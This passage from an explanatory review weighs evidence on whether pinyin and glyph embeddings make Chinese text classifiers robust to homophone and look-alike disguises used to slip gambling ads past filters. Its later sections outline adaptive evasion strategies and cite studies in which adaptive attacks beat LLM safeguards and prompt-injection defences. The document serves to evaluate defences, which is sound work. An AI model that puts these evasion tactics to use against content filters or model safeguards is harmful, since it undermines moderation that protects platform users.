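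Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on extra sentences without any word swaps, and it still scored 0.803 on the altered test. About two thirds of its improvement from 0.653 to 0.876 therefore didn't depend on homophones.

The altered test was also fairly easy. Before training on any altered examples, BERT scored only 0.014 lower on it than on unaltered text, whereas the attacks in Su and colleagues' tests often lowered ordinary encoders' accuracy by 20 points or more. Wu and colleagues didn't search for the most damaging swaps. Their similarity filter may even have removed some of them, since a swap that disrupts BERT is likely to disrupt Sentence-BERT too.

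After training, all four models scored higher on altered sentences than on unaltered ones, although disguising an insult shouldn't make it easier to recognise. The same dictionary and procedure produced the altered sentences for both training and testing, so the models may have learned patterns specific to that method. Wu and colleagues didn't test any encoder that had pinyin or glyph embeddings, so their study shows that training on altered text helps, but not that it makes such embeddings unnecessary.

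### How well large language models know pronunciation

A pinyin embedding supplies pronunciations that the model might otherwise lack, but large language models have much less need for it. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) tested eight models on the pinyin of 5,345 characters, each with a single pronunciation. On the most common characters, Qwen3-8B scored 99.3%, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 made no mistakes, and native speakers scored 98%. On less common characters, Qwen3-8B scored 91% and native speakers 72%.

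Using this knowledge was much harder. Yue and colleagues took well-known four-character idioms and replaced all four characters with exact homophones. For example, 身临其境 ("as if one were there in person") became 呻鳞骑竟, which has the same pronunciation, shēn lín qí jìng, but is meaningless. The models had to name the original idiom. In separate tests, they had to write the pinyin of the meaningless version or name the idiom from its pinyin. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

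| Model | Homophones to pinyin | Pinyin to idiom | Homophones to idiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 82.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.5 | 95.4 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 94.6 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 |

Qwen3-8B found the idiom 15% of the time when it had to answer directly. If it had first written out the pinyin and then used it to find the idiom, it should have succeeded about 79% of the time (0.956 × 0.826). DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in the examples Yue and colleagues examined, it converts the characters to pinyin first. People solved almost all of these puzzles.

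The idioms were presented without context, but an advertisement usually provides some. In another test, the models had to find the homophone pun in a sentence and name the word it stood for. All of them found at least 90% of the puns, but Qwen3-8B named the intended word only 35% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. In the gambling advertisement, such a model would probably detect that "spinach" is out of place, but it might not connect the word with gambling.

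These results weaken the case for a pinyin embedding in large models, which have already learned the pronunciations from text. Many of them still lack a direct link between words that sound alike. A pinyin embedding could provide that link, but it would be much simpler for the platform to convert each message to pinyin and include it in the model's instructions as ordinary text. Qwen3-8B's improvement from 15% to 83% when it received the pinyin suggests that this could work, although advertisers' slang may be harder to recover than famous idioms.

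The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025. Larger models and those that reasoned before answering did better, so the leading models of late 2026 probably need even less help.

### Cost, speed and small models

Supporters of pinyin and glyph embeddings can reply that a platform can't run a large reasoning model on every message. Computation per token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, so Qwen2.5-7B, with about 7 billion, needs some 60 times as much as BERT, with about 110 million. With that extra computation, it achieved an F1 score of 0.876 on the altered comments in Wu and colleagues' test, compared with BERT's 0.804. Reasoning requires still more computation, because the model has to generate a long text before it answers.

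SeeTok is still far larger than BERT, even though reading images reduces its computation. On a set of English questions, the same 3-billion-parameter model needed 3.12 trillion operations and 5.0 seconds to respond when reading tokens, but 0.92 trillion operations and 3.3 seconds when reading images.

Small language models also have more trouble with homophones. Yue and colleagues gave the idiom puzzles to Qwen3 models of different sizes:

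| Parameters | Correct without reasoning, % | Correct with reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 1.7 billion | 0 | 8 |
| 4 billion | 8 | 41 |
| 235 billion | 37 | 98 |

Even the smallest of these has about four times as many parameters as ChineseBERT. The same pattern appears when a model receives text in unfamiliar pieces, as it often does with altered text. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) split English maths problems into single characters. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, while Qwen3-0.6B's fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

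This is the best argument for giving small models pronunciations directly, but the evidence is indirect because nobody in these studies fine-tuned the small models for the task or gave ChineseBERT the same puzzles. Pinyin input also did little for ChineseBERT in the spelling tests unless the model had trained on relevant examples.

The objection about computation doesn't apply to the other two alternatives. BERT runs as fast after training on altered sentences as it did before. NoIndex makes it faster because many of its tokens cover whole words. On long descriptions of mobile apps, Si and colleagues reduced the average input from 289 tokens to 175, and fine-tuning took 69% of the usual time. Much of this advantage comes from using words as tokens, not from pinyin. With a vocabulary of 60,000, ordinary sub-word tokenization needed 176 tokens and NoIndex needed 164. Su and colleagues say that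 RoCBert's added vectors require very little computation, but these two methods require no extra computation.

However, NoIndex needs pretraining from scratch. RoCBert's advantage over these simpler alternatives has to come from covering both sound and shape without new altered examples for every filter.

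## Do the gains come from the embeddings or from the training data?

RoCBert and RoChBert both add information on sound and shape and train on altered text. Separating the effects of these two additions requires four versions of the same model. Let A<sub>0</sub> be the model's accuracy under attack with neither addition, A<sub>E</sub> its accuracy with only the embeddings, A<sub>T</sub> with only the altered training text, and A<sub>ET</sub> with both.

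If the gains come from the embeddings, A<sub>E</sub> should be close to A<sub>ET</sub>, and a platform could fine-tune ChineseBERT on ordinary advertisements and expect it to recognise 菠菜 ("spinach") as 博彩 ("gambling"). If they come from the training data, A<sub>T</sub> should be close to A<sub>ET</sub>, and the platform could keep its ordinary BERT and add altered examples to its training data.

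The two additions may also need each other, if only altered examples give the model a reason to use its pinyin. In that case the embeddings should help more when the model has trained on altered text, and this difference should be positive:

(A<sub>ET</sub> − A<sub>T</sub>) − (A<sub>E</sub> − A<sub>0</sub>).

### ChineseBERT as a test of embeddings alone

ChineseBERT has both embeddings but was not trained on homophones or look-alikes, so it can stand in for A<sub>E</sub>. The table shows by how many percentage points ChineseBERT and RoCBert each beat the best encoder without these embeddings, using scores that Su and colleagues measured under the Argot attack.

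| Task | ChineseBERT's lead | RoCBert's lead | ChineseBERT's share of RoCBert's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short news (TNEWS) | 8.3 | 10.3 | 81% |
| Sentence inference (CMNLI) | 1.6 | 9.7 | 17% |
| Question matching (AFQMC) | 1.2 | 10.9 | 11% |
| Reviews (ChnSentiCorp) | 1.1 | 21.8 | 5% |
| Keywords of abstracts (CSL) | 0.1 | 9.4 | 1% |

On the reviews, ChineseBERT scores 47.78%, which is 3.4 points above MacBERT (44.34%) but 1.1 points above plain BERT (46.65%). Only the TNEWS results fit the view that the embeddings alone are enough.

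Even on TNEWS, the pinyin and character-image embeddings may not fully explain ChineseBERT's lead. The model also beats the best ordinary encoder there by 5.8 points under TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms that seldom sound or look like the original words. Some other feature, such as its pretraining text, probably contributes.

The same reasoning applies to RoCBert. On the reviews, it scores 83.11% under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, while ChineseBERT scores 65.73%. Pinyin and character-image embeddings can hardly explain a 17-point gap on synonyms, but RoCBert's pretraining could, because it included synonym swaps.

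The attacks in the RoChBERT paper should suit ChineseBERT better, because every substitute sounds or looks like the original. Zhang and colleagues compared ChineseBERT with four ordinary encoders, none of them trained on altered text. These are the percentages of TextBugger attacks that succeeded when the attack could alter at most 20% of a text, so lower is better.

| Task | Four ordinary encoders | ChineseBERT |
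|---|---|---|
| Hotel and product reviews (ChnSentiCorp) | 53.3–69.3 | 42.7 |
| Film reviews (DMSC) | 53.9–76.3 | 59.4 |
| News in five classes (THUCNews) | 30.0–46.9 | 36.2 |
| Sentence inference (OCNLI) | 32.5–37.1 | 35.3 |

ChineseBERT is clearly the hardest to attack on ChnSentiCorp, but on each of the other tasks at least one ordinary encoder does better. The ordinary encoders differ from one another by as much as 22 points, although none of them has sound or shape embeddings. A lead of a few points over one ordinary encoder is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings help.

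### RoCBert with parts removed

ChineseBERT and RoCBert differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the cause of the gains. Su and colleagues ran an ablation that keeps the rest of the model constant. They pretrained small-scale versions of RoCBert on one million texts in a single pass and tested them on TNEWS. The last column shows how many points of accuracy each version loses under the Argot attack.

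| Version | Unaltered, % | Under Argot, % | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RoCBert | 55.38 | 44.59 | 10.8 |
| Without glyph embedding | 53.35 | 41.86 | 11.5 |
| Without pinyin embedding | 54.71 | 42.08 | 12.6 |
| Image network not trained beforehand | 53.29 | 40.08 | 13.2 |
| Without prediction of hidden characters | 54.97 | 39.25 | 15.7 |
| Without contrastive loss | 54.63 | 33.75 | 20.9 |

RoCBert's altered sentences enter pretraining through the contrastive loss, so the version without this loss has the embeddings but essentially no altered sentences. It scores 10.8 points below the full model under the Argot attack. Removing either the pinyin or the character-image embedding lowers the score by only about a quarter as much.

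Removing the glyph embedding lowers the score under Argot by 2.7 points, but it also lowers the score on unaltered text by 2.0 points, so only 0.7 points of the drop are due to the attack. The same calculation gives 1.8 points for removing the pinyin embedding and about 10 for removing the contrastive loss.

The loss could help even without disguised sentences, since contrastive learning can improve sentence vectors in general. Su and colleagues tested this with SimCSE, a method that produces two vectors for the same unaltered sentence by randomly switching off parts of the network. It rarely helped against the attacks, so the altered sentences evidently matter as well as the objective that uses them.

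The benefit of RoCBert's glyph embedding also depends on altered data. Before the main pretraining, Su and colleagues trained the embedding's image network to give a character nearly the same vector as a look-alike or its split form. Without this step, adding the glyph embedding lowered accuracy under the Argot attack from 41.86% to 40.08%.

However, the ablation doesn't include a version that removes both embeddings but keeps the contrastive loss. If the sound and shape embeddings contribute independently, removing both should lower the score under Argot by 2.7 + 2.5 = 5.2 points, to about 39%. The altered sentences would then account for more of the robustness than the embeddings do. A score near 34% would mean that the altered sentences add almost no robustness unless the model also has at least one of the embeddings.

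The second outcome is plausible because the embeddings overlap. 微 and 薇 share their pronunciation and most of their strokes, so a model that loses either embedding can still connect them through the other. Removing one embedding at a time may therefore understate what the two contribute together. The experiments also lack a version with neither the embeddings nor the contrastive loss. The ordinary encoders in the main comparison can't replace it, because their pretraining lasted much longer.

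Small differences in this table also deserve little weight. Su and colleagues report one score per version, so readers can't tell how much of a one- or two-point difference is due to chance. When they trained the pinyin embedding separately beforehand, accuracy under Argot was a point lower, at 43.56%, yet they describe the effect as a marginal improvement.

### What happens when every model trains on altered text

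If the gains come from the training data, ordinary encoders should catch up once they are trained on altered examples too. Su and colleagues' test on toxic messages comes close to checking this. They combined their 2,000 toxic messages with 2,000 randomly chosen harmless ones and fine-tuned every encoder on 80% of the total.

| Encoder | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| RoCBert | 87.10 |
| ERNIE-Gram | 85.94 |
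| BERT-wwm | 85.70 |
| ChineseBERT | 85.52 |
| MacBERT | 85.26 |
| BERT | 85.11 |

On this test set, the models that trailed RoCBert by 20 points or more under automatic attacks on reviews are within two points of it. The set contains only about 400 messages, so RoCBert's lead over ERNIE-Gram is about five messages. ChineseBERT does slightly worse than two encoders that have no information on sound or shape.

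But this test may hide a benefit of the embeddings. Most toxic messages were disguised, while the harmless ones were a random sample and probably contained few disguises, so a classifier could score well just by flagging odd characters, without identifying what they stand for.

For each of their five main tasks, Su and colleagues also applied adversarial training to the best rival model, which on four tasks was an ordinary encoder, either MacBERT or ERNIE-Gram. The altered examples greatly improved the rivals and brought them close to RoCBert, which still did better in some cases. Adding the same examples to RoCBert's fine-tuning made it even more robust. These results suggest that altered examples can replace much of what RoCBert offers, at least when developers know the attack. Wu and colleagues' altered comments likewise improved an ordinary BERT.

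Su and colleagues object that adversarial training "peeps" at the attack, which is fair for TextFooler and Argot. But their own algorithm for altering text, ADV, also produced RoCBert's pretraining examples, so RoCBert has much the same advantage against ADV.

A later experiment suggests that the embeddings contribute more. In *MMBERT*, Xue, Dou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned encoders to detect hate speech in ToxiCloakCN, a set of 4,582 comments disguised with homophones, emoji and similar tricks. The harmless comments are apparently disguised too, so a model can't just treat disguise as a sign of hate. ChineseBERT classified 86.3% of the comments correctly, compared with 81.1% for RoBERTa and 80.6% for BERT.

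ChineseBERT led RoBERTa by 5.2 points on disguised comments and by 2.0 points on undisguised comments from a related set, so about three points of its lead are specific to disguises. This is the best sign that ChineseBERT's embeddings help once the model has been trained on altered examples. But this is only one comparison on about 460 test comments, and Xue and colleagues chose each model's training settings by its results on the test set.

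Their own model, MMBERT, goes beyond pinyin and glyph embeddings by feeding BERT synthesised speech and images of each text alongside the text itself. Accuracy on the disguised comments was 91.2% with speech, 87.7% with images and 94.3% with both. For homophones, the model gave more weight to the part of the network that specialises in speech, which suggests that it was using the sound.

MMBERT learned to turn speech and images into vectors partly by matching altered texts to their originals, and ChineseBERT had no such training. MMBERT's central network is also 47% larger than BERT, and Xue and colleagues don't report results for a text-only version with the same size and training. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of adding sound and shape from the effect of training on altered text, and RoCBert's comparison has the same problem.

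### RoChBert's graph, altered examples and extra layers

RoChBert's ablation comes closer to the four versions needed. Zhang and colleagues used BERT on film reviews and attacked each version with TextBugger. The graph vectors take the place of embeddings here. The table shows attack success rates as percentages, so lower is better.

| Version | Unlimited | Limited to 20% of the text | Average share of text altered |
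|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.75 | 60.19 | 13.79 |
| With graph vectors | 71.53 | 50.32 | 16.40 |
| With altered examples | 68.01 | 48.01 | 17.56 |
| With both, simply joined | 73.16 | 19.36 | 40.69 |
| Full RoChBert | 36.36 | 29.22 | 12.43 |

The graph and the altered examples are about equally useful on their own, but together they do far more against limited attacks. Adding the graph lowers the success rate of limited attacks by 9.9 points without altered examples and by 28.7 points with them. One would expect this if a model has to learn from altered text how to use information on sound and shape.

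In unlimited attacks, however, adding the graph to the model trained on altered examples raises the attacker's success rate from 68% to 73%. The attacker has to change 41% of the characters on average, more than twice as many as without the graph. Such heavily altered text is often hard to read, so the success rate of limited attacks is probably more relevant to a platform.

The full RoChBert halves the unlimited rate, but its limited rate is 29%, compared with 19% for the simply joined version. Zhang and colleagues consider the full version the best overall. On their figures, the simpler version would better suit a platform mainly concerned about lightly altered, readable advertisements.

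The full version's two extra transformer layers let the text and graph vectors interact. This interaction may explain the fall in the unlimited rate, as Zhang and colleagues believe, but the layers also give the model more capacity to learn from altered examples. Telling these two explanations apart would require training the same layers on the same examples without useful graph vectors.

*Phonetic-enriched Text Representation for Chinese Sentiment Analysis with Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used a suitable control, replacing phonetic features with random ones. This keeps the extra input but removes the information about sound. The equivalent for RoChBert would be a version with shuffled graph vectors. *Glyph-aware Embedding of Chinese Characters* (2017) had already urged caution in measuring the contribution of glyph features, because neural networks are so hard to interpret.

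In another comparison, ordinary adversarial training, which uses altered examples, was much less effective than RoChBert. On hotel and product reviews, it lowered TextBugger's limited success rate against BERT from 69% to 64%, while RoChBert lowered it to 35%. For PWWS, the rate fell from 68% to 50% with adversarial training and to 32% with RoChBert. Part of RoChBert's advantage may come from training on partly altered texts.

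### Comparisons that keep the training data the same

Research on spelling correction includes the controlled comparison that RoCBert lacks. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling Check*, Yin and Wan (2023) trained nine models on the same set of about two million news sentences, with roughly 5% of the characters replaced by similar ones. Some models received only the characters, while others also received information about their sound, shape or both. The table shows sentence-level F1 scores, where a sentence counts only if the model finds or corrects every error in it.

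| Input | Finding errors | Correcting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Characters only (BERT) | 79.9 | 59.1 |
| Characters and pinyin | 81.2 | 63.4 |
| Characters and images | 79.2 | 62.3 |
| Characters, speech features and images | 80.8 | 64.2 |
| Characters and pinyin, vectors added together first | 63.8 | 44.1 |

Even when trained on the same altered text, models with sound and shape embeddings correct more errors than BERT, but they are hardly better at finding them. This is because BERT can already detect from the context that a character is out of place. Sound and shape help a model choose the right replacement. This supports the suspicion, raised about Su and colleagues' toxic messages, that the embeddings add little if a filter only has to detect that something is wrong.

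How the pinyin is combined with the characters can matter more than the information it adds. When Yin and Wan added the pinyin vectors to the character vectors before encoding, performance fell 15 points below that of BERT alone, probably because the addition disturbed the vectors that BERT's layers had learned to process. In RoCBert's ablation, simple addition lowered performance by only 1.3 points under Argot. RoCBert was pretrained with the combined vectors, whereas Yin and Wan added the pinyin to an existing BERT.

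Adding sound and shape information gives almost no advantage when the training data contains the same swaps as the test. In that case, BERT reached a character-level correction F1 score of 92.6, and the model with speech features and images reached 92.7. On the general test, which also included new swaps, they scored 81.6 and 84.5. Training on altered examples can therefore replace the embeddings for the swaps those examples cover, while the embeddings help with other swaps.

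Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *READIN*, come closest to testing all four combinations on a classification task. They had people retype questions quickly on pinyin keyboards without correcting mistakes, and also used speech-recognition errors like those in their study of sub-character tokenization. The models had to recognise pairs of questions with the same meaning.

The researchers compared an ordinary tokenizer with the pinyin tokenizer from that study. They fine-tuned each model on unaltered questions, then again with an equal number of questions containing random homophones. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

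| Model | Unaltered | Typing errors | Speech errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 75.8 | 49.6 | 42.2 |
| Ordinary tokens, homophone training | 69.8 | 49.4 | 46.4 |
| Pinyin tokens | 74.0 | 50.9 | 45.2 |
| Pinyin tokens, homophone training | 73.7 | 54.2 | 52.9 |

Pinyin raises accuracy on speech errors by 3.0 points without homophone training and by 6.6 points with it. For typing errors, the gains are 1.3 and 4.8 points. Combining pinyin with homophone training therefore adds about 3.5 points beyond the sum of their separate effects for each error type. The gain isn't due to a greater tendency to label any two questions as the same, since that would also have raised the score on unaltered pairs for the model with both.

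This is good evidence that pronunciation information and training on homophones reinforce each other. The evidence is indirect for RoCBert and ChineseBERT, because Si and colleagues replaced the usual tokens with pinyin, whereas those models add pinyin as a separate vector. The errors they tested were also accidental, and an attacker who searches for damaging characters might widen or narrow the gap.

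### Does a model use the sound it has?

Scores alone can't show whether a model relies on its pinyin and glyph embeddings. In the spelling study by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from RoChBert's, ChineseBERT's vectors held extra information on sound, but this didn't help it correct unfamiliar swaps. Its F1 score was 33.2, and BERT's was 33.3. When the training data included the test's swaps, ChineseBERT scored 74.6 and BERT 72.7.

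ReaLiSe is a spelling corrector with separate networks for sound and images. When its training data left out the character swaps used in the test, the wrong character in the input still shifted its prediction towards the right one in 78% of the relevant cases, compared with 42% for BERT. But this influence did not reliably lead to the right answer, and the model's F1 score was only 28.1. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such models rely too heavily on corrections they have memorised.

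These results are less favourable to sound and shape embeddings than Yin and Wan's. One study used learners' mistakes, while the other used computer-generated swaps, and Yin and Wan's general test mixed familiar swaps with new ones. The models' designs also differ, so neither study establishes how much a pinyin embedding can help with new homophones.

Newer language models show a similar gap between having information and using it. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (Ji, Hu and Hu, 2026) examined models that have no pinyin embedding. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal numbers could read a character's initial consonant, its final (the rest of the syllable) and its tone. In Qwen2.5-7B, initials and finals became much easier to read in deeper layers. The spelling study's probe covered only the vectors before the first layer, so it may have missed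 some of the information in ordinary models.

Tone was already easy to read before the first layer, but the models made little use of it. When choosing between a true homophone and a character that differed only in tone, the ordinary Qwen2.5 models were right 51% to 56% of the time, hardly better than guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 72.7% of the time, compared with over 90% when the consonant or the rest of the syllable differed. This weakness may do little harm in a content filter, which should match 菠菜 to 博彩 even though their tones differ.

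Ji and colleagues then changed the models' internal representations directly to see whether their answers would change. For example, they pushed a character's representation from the initial "j" towards "l" and measured whether characters beginning with "l" became more likely. Characters with the new sound had an average peak advantage over those with the old sound of 0.52 for initials, 0.40 for finals and 0.16 for tones, where zero means that both groups are equally likely. A related model with audio training contained more readable information about sound but was no easier to steer.

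This kind of intervention could address the dispute over RoCBert more directly than another comparison of scores. Researchers could take many disguised gambling advertisements that RoCBert classifies correctly, replace the pinyin vector of a substituted character such as 菠 with that of an unrelated character, and leave the token and glyph vectors unchanged. If the classifications rarely change, RoCBert is classifying the advertisements by something other than sound.

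## Do the gains survive an attacker who adapts?

The attacks used to score RoCBert and RoChBert were not tailored to the models' use of sound and shape. If a filter starts to recognise 菠菜 ("spinach") as 博彩 ("gambling"), a real advertiser will try something else, and he can read in the published papers what the filter responds to.

Researchers can test a defence in three ways, from easiest to hardest for the defence:

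1. With fixed texts, they collect or generate altered texts once and give the same ones to every model.
2. With a rerun attack, they run an existing program such as TextBugger on the defended model itself. The program finds the swaps that damage that particular model most, but its substitutes are the usual ones.
3. With an adaptive attack, they study how the defence works and design an attack against it.

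*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it. The only limits on what the attacker can know and do are those in the threat model. If the developers later change the defence, they need a new attack that accounts for the change.

This standard exists because weaker tests have misled researchers many times. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them. Nearly all the original papers had included attacks that their authors considered adaptive, but often they had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues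 also warn that a model trained on examples from a weak attack will not resist stronger ones, which matters for RoChBert because its training examples come from standard attack programs.

The problem has continued with large language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against forbidden requests and hidden instructions. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported attack success rates near zero. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's models, also treats non-adaptive attacks as a useful baseline that often fails to account for what a resourceful attacker can do.

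These failures don't prove that RoCBert or RoChBert would fail. The thirteen older defences mostly protected image classifiers, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly, and their designers claimed they could withstand attackers who knew all the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues claim much less for RoChBert, whose attacker sees only the model's outputs, though such an attacker can still know RoChBert's design.

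### How far the Chinese studies go

Sun and colleagues ran none of these tests on ChineseBERT. The developers of RoCBert and RoChBert used only black-box attacks, which are rerun attacks at most. Zhang and colleagues write that RoChBert holds up "even in adaptive settings", but they mean that they raised the cap on altered text from 10% to 50%, which is a useful check but doesn't change the attack itself.

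Li and colleagues also claim that TextShield is robust to adaptive attacks. Their attacker can query the classifier for its confidence and uses a version of TextBugger that they extended to six kinds of Chinese alteration, a wider choice than RoChBert's attackers had. This is still a rerun attack, because they based the alterations on what users commonly do and not on weaknesses of TextShield.

Li and colleagues also tested the same models on ready-made altered texts, so their results show how much difference rerunning the attack makes. These are attack success rates, in per cent, against TextCNN used as an abuse detector.

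| Version | Ready-made texts | Rerun attack |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 35.4 | 68.7 |
| Intermediate fusion | 37.1 | 62.2 |
| Intermediate fusion and correction | 8.8 | 21.9 |

The gap between fixed texts and an adaptive attack can be far larger. In *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) altered reviews to mislead a small encoder, DistilBERT, and then gave them to an ordinary BERT, whose accuracy fell from 95.5% to 80.0%. When they ran the attack on BERT itself, it succeeded 96.2% of the time, which would leave accuracy at about 4%. Good results on fixed texts, such as MMBERT's on disguised hate speech, are therefore weak evidence of how a filter will perform when somebody is actively probing it.

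### RoChBert under rerun attacks

RoChBert's main results provide the fullest evidence from rerun attacks. Zhang and colleagues protected four encoders on four tasks and attacked each with TextBugger, PWWS and random swaps, using 1,000 test texts per task. The table shows attack success rates in per cent without and with RoChBert, averaged over the four encoders.

| Task | TextBugger, unlimited | TextBugger, limited | PWWS, unlimited | PWWS, limited |
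|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel and product reviews | 97 → 62 | 60 → 33 | 80 → 65 | 53 → 25 |
| Film reviews | 90 → 45 | 65 → 32 | 82 → 66 | 62 → 43 |
| News in five classes | 76 → 10 | 38 → 8 | 77 → 67 | 25 → 6 |
| Sentence inference (OCNLI) | 70 → 51 | 36 → 22 | 61 → 51 | 44 → 32 |

RoChBert helps on every task, and its gains against limited attacks are substantial. But TextBugger still succeeds against about a third of the reviews, even when it can alter only 20% of the text.

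The test conditions also favoured RoChBert. Zhang and colleagues trained each protected model on altered texts from one attack, then tested it with the same attack and the same procedure for generating substitutes. An adaptive attacker would look for substitutes that the training had missed.

Individual results vary a great deal around these averages:

| Encoder, task and attack | Unlimited | Limited | Average share of text altered |
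|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-wwm-ext, film reviews, TextBugger | 99.79 → 40.36 | 69.31 → 29.98 | 16.35 → 14.65 |
| RoBERTa, news, TextBugger | 81.24 → 5.49 | 30.27 → 4.88 | 28.46 → 7.70 |
| BERT-wwm, news, PWWS | 73.77 → 76.60 | 36.27 → 5.19 | 35.17 → 64.00 |

The reductions of 59.43 and 39.33 percentage points in Zhang and colleagues' abstract come from the top row. Their best case is RoBERTa on news, where the unlimited rate drops by almost 76 points.

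With BERT-wwm on news, adding RoChBert slightly raises the attacker's unlimited success rate, but the attacker has to rewrite 64% of the characters on average. The limited rate falls, because the share of successful attacks that stay within the 20% cap drops from about half to 7%. If text with 64% of its characters replaced is unreadable, RoChBert has worked here and the unlimited rate fails to show it, but if people can still follow such text, the limited rate greatly overstates the defence.

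The average share of altered text can also be misleading, because it covers only successful attacks. With RoBERTa on news, it falls from 28% to 8% because the few attacks that still succeed are the ones that never needed many swaps, not because attacking has become easier.

### A weak search can look like a strong defence

On news, TextBugger misled the unprotected BERT in 58% of cases, while random swaps with the same kind of substitutes misled it in 81%. A targeted attack should do at least as well as random swaps, so TextBugger evidently stops before it has tried all its options. The fall in its success rate to 5.49% in the best case may therefore partly reflect TextBugger's limits.

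Another result from the same paper supports this. After BERT was trained on TextBugger's texts, TextBugger succeeded against it on news in only 9.7% of cases, but PWWS succeeded in 81.1%. Under the cap, PWWS succeeded in only 7.0%. The protection against light alteration is therefore more believable than the very low attack success rates without the cap.

*Obfuscated Gradients* recommends running several attacks and counting a text as safe only if it withstands all of them, which requires no new attack. Suppose two attacks each mislead a classifier on 40 of 100 texts. If the two sets of texts don't overlap, an attacker who can use both attacks succeeds on 80. Zhang and colleagues report each attack separately, so the combined rates are unknown, but for the BERT trained on TextBugger's texts the unlimited rate must be at least 81%.

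RoChBert's reported results are weak on very short texts. The second sentences in OCNLI average 11 characters, so the cap allows two swaps. With that cap, TextBugger's success rate against them fell from 47.5% for plain BERT to 36.4% with RoChBert. Without the cap, the rate was 98.8% for plain BERT and 98.0% with RoChBert. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing a few characters greatly alters the representation of such a short sentence.

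### ChineseBERT and a spelling corrector under the same attacks

ChineseBERT went through the same tests. These are TextBugger's success rates against it and the standard BERT.

| Task | BERT, unlimited | ChineseBERT, unlimited | BERT, limited | ChineseBERT, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel and product reviews | 97.45 | 93.25 | 69.26 | 42.67 |
| Film reviews | 78.75 | 92.20 | 60.19 | 59.37 |
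| News in five classes | 58.43 | 69.80 | 43.21 | 36.23 |
| Sentence inference (OCNLI) | 65.84 | 73.78 | 35.95 | 35.27 |

Under the cap, ChineseBERT's advantage is again large only on hotel and product reviews. Without a cap, ChineseBERT is easier to mislead than BERT on three of the four tasks. The PWWS results under the cap are similar, with a large gain on hotel and product reviews (67.7% for BERT and 41.0% for ChineseBERT) and a small loss on OCNLI. Zhang and colleagues call the improvement over ordinary models "very limited", which seems fair. But they didn't train ChineseBERT on altered examples, so the comparison with RoChBert is uneven.

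They also tried putting a general-purpose spelling corrector, pycorrector, in front of each of the four encoders. The attack treated the corrector and classifier as a single system, choosing swaps by their effect on the final decision. Under the cap, adding the corrector raised TextBugger's success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, usually by a few points. For BERT on hotel and product reviews, the rate rose from 69.3% to 71.3%. The corrector also introduced errors and lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews by almost a point.

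Correctors can look better on fixed texts, as one did on users' disguised spam in the AdvGraph experiments. Rerunning the attack against the corrector removes much of this benefit, because the attack program keeps the swaps that the corrector misses or gets wrong. TextShield's corrector did much better, probably because Li and colleagues trained it on two million pairs of altered and original texts per task, made with the same kinds of alteration as the attack.

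### What knowledge of the embeddings could change

Let R(x) be all the altered versions of a text x that people would still understand, and let f be 1 if the classifier gets a version right and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy that matters to a platform facing the best possible attacker is

A(R) = (1/n) Σ<sub>x</sub> min<sub>x′∈R(x)</sub> f(x′),

where n is the number of texts. The minimum means that one successful disguise is enough. An attack program covers only some of these versions, T(x). Because a minimum over fewer versions can't be lower,

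A(R) ≤ A(T) ≤ measured accuracy under attack.

The second inequality holds because the program may also fail to find successful disguises within T. Published scores are therefore upper limits on a filter's real robustness, as long as the altered texts in the test are readable.

A better search narrows the second gap. Wang, Yang and colleagues attacked BERT on hotel and product reviews, using the same substitutes but different ways of choosing among them. Ranking words by the effect of deleting them, much as TextBugger does, succeeded 88.3% of the time and altered 23.2% of the characters on average. A search that kept adjusting its choices succeeded 96.2% of the time and altered only 13.4%. The better search brought the average alteration from above the usual 20% cap to well below it, so success rates measured under a cap can be affected by this problem too.

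An attacker who knows how the defence works can narrow the first gap, because they can tell which disguises are worth trying. A model that uses sound and shape should cope best with disguises that preserve both, such as 薇 for 微. The attacker could therefore concentrate on disguises that readers understand mainly from context.

Attackers can also target the added pinyin and image embeddings. One weak point is that ChineseBERT can choose the wrong pronunciation for a character. *Character-level Adversarial Samples Generation Approach for Chinese Text Classification* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that swaps involving characters with more than one pronunciation can mislead several sentiment classifiers. Such swaps might do more damage to a model that relies on pinyin, or the model's other inputs might compensate.

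Access to a model's weights would help an attacker further, as it did in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*. Anyone can download RoCBert, so an attacker may know the encoder well even if the platform keeps its fine-tuned classifier secret.

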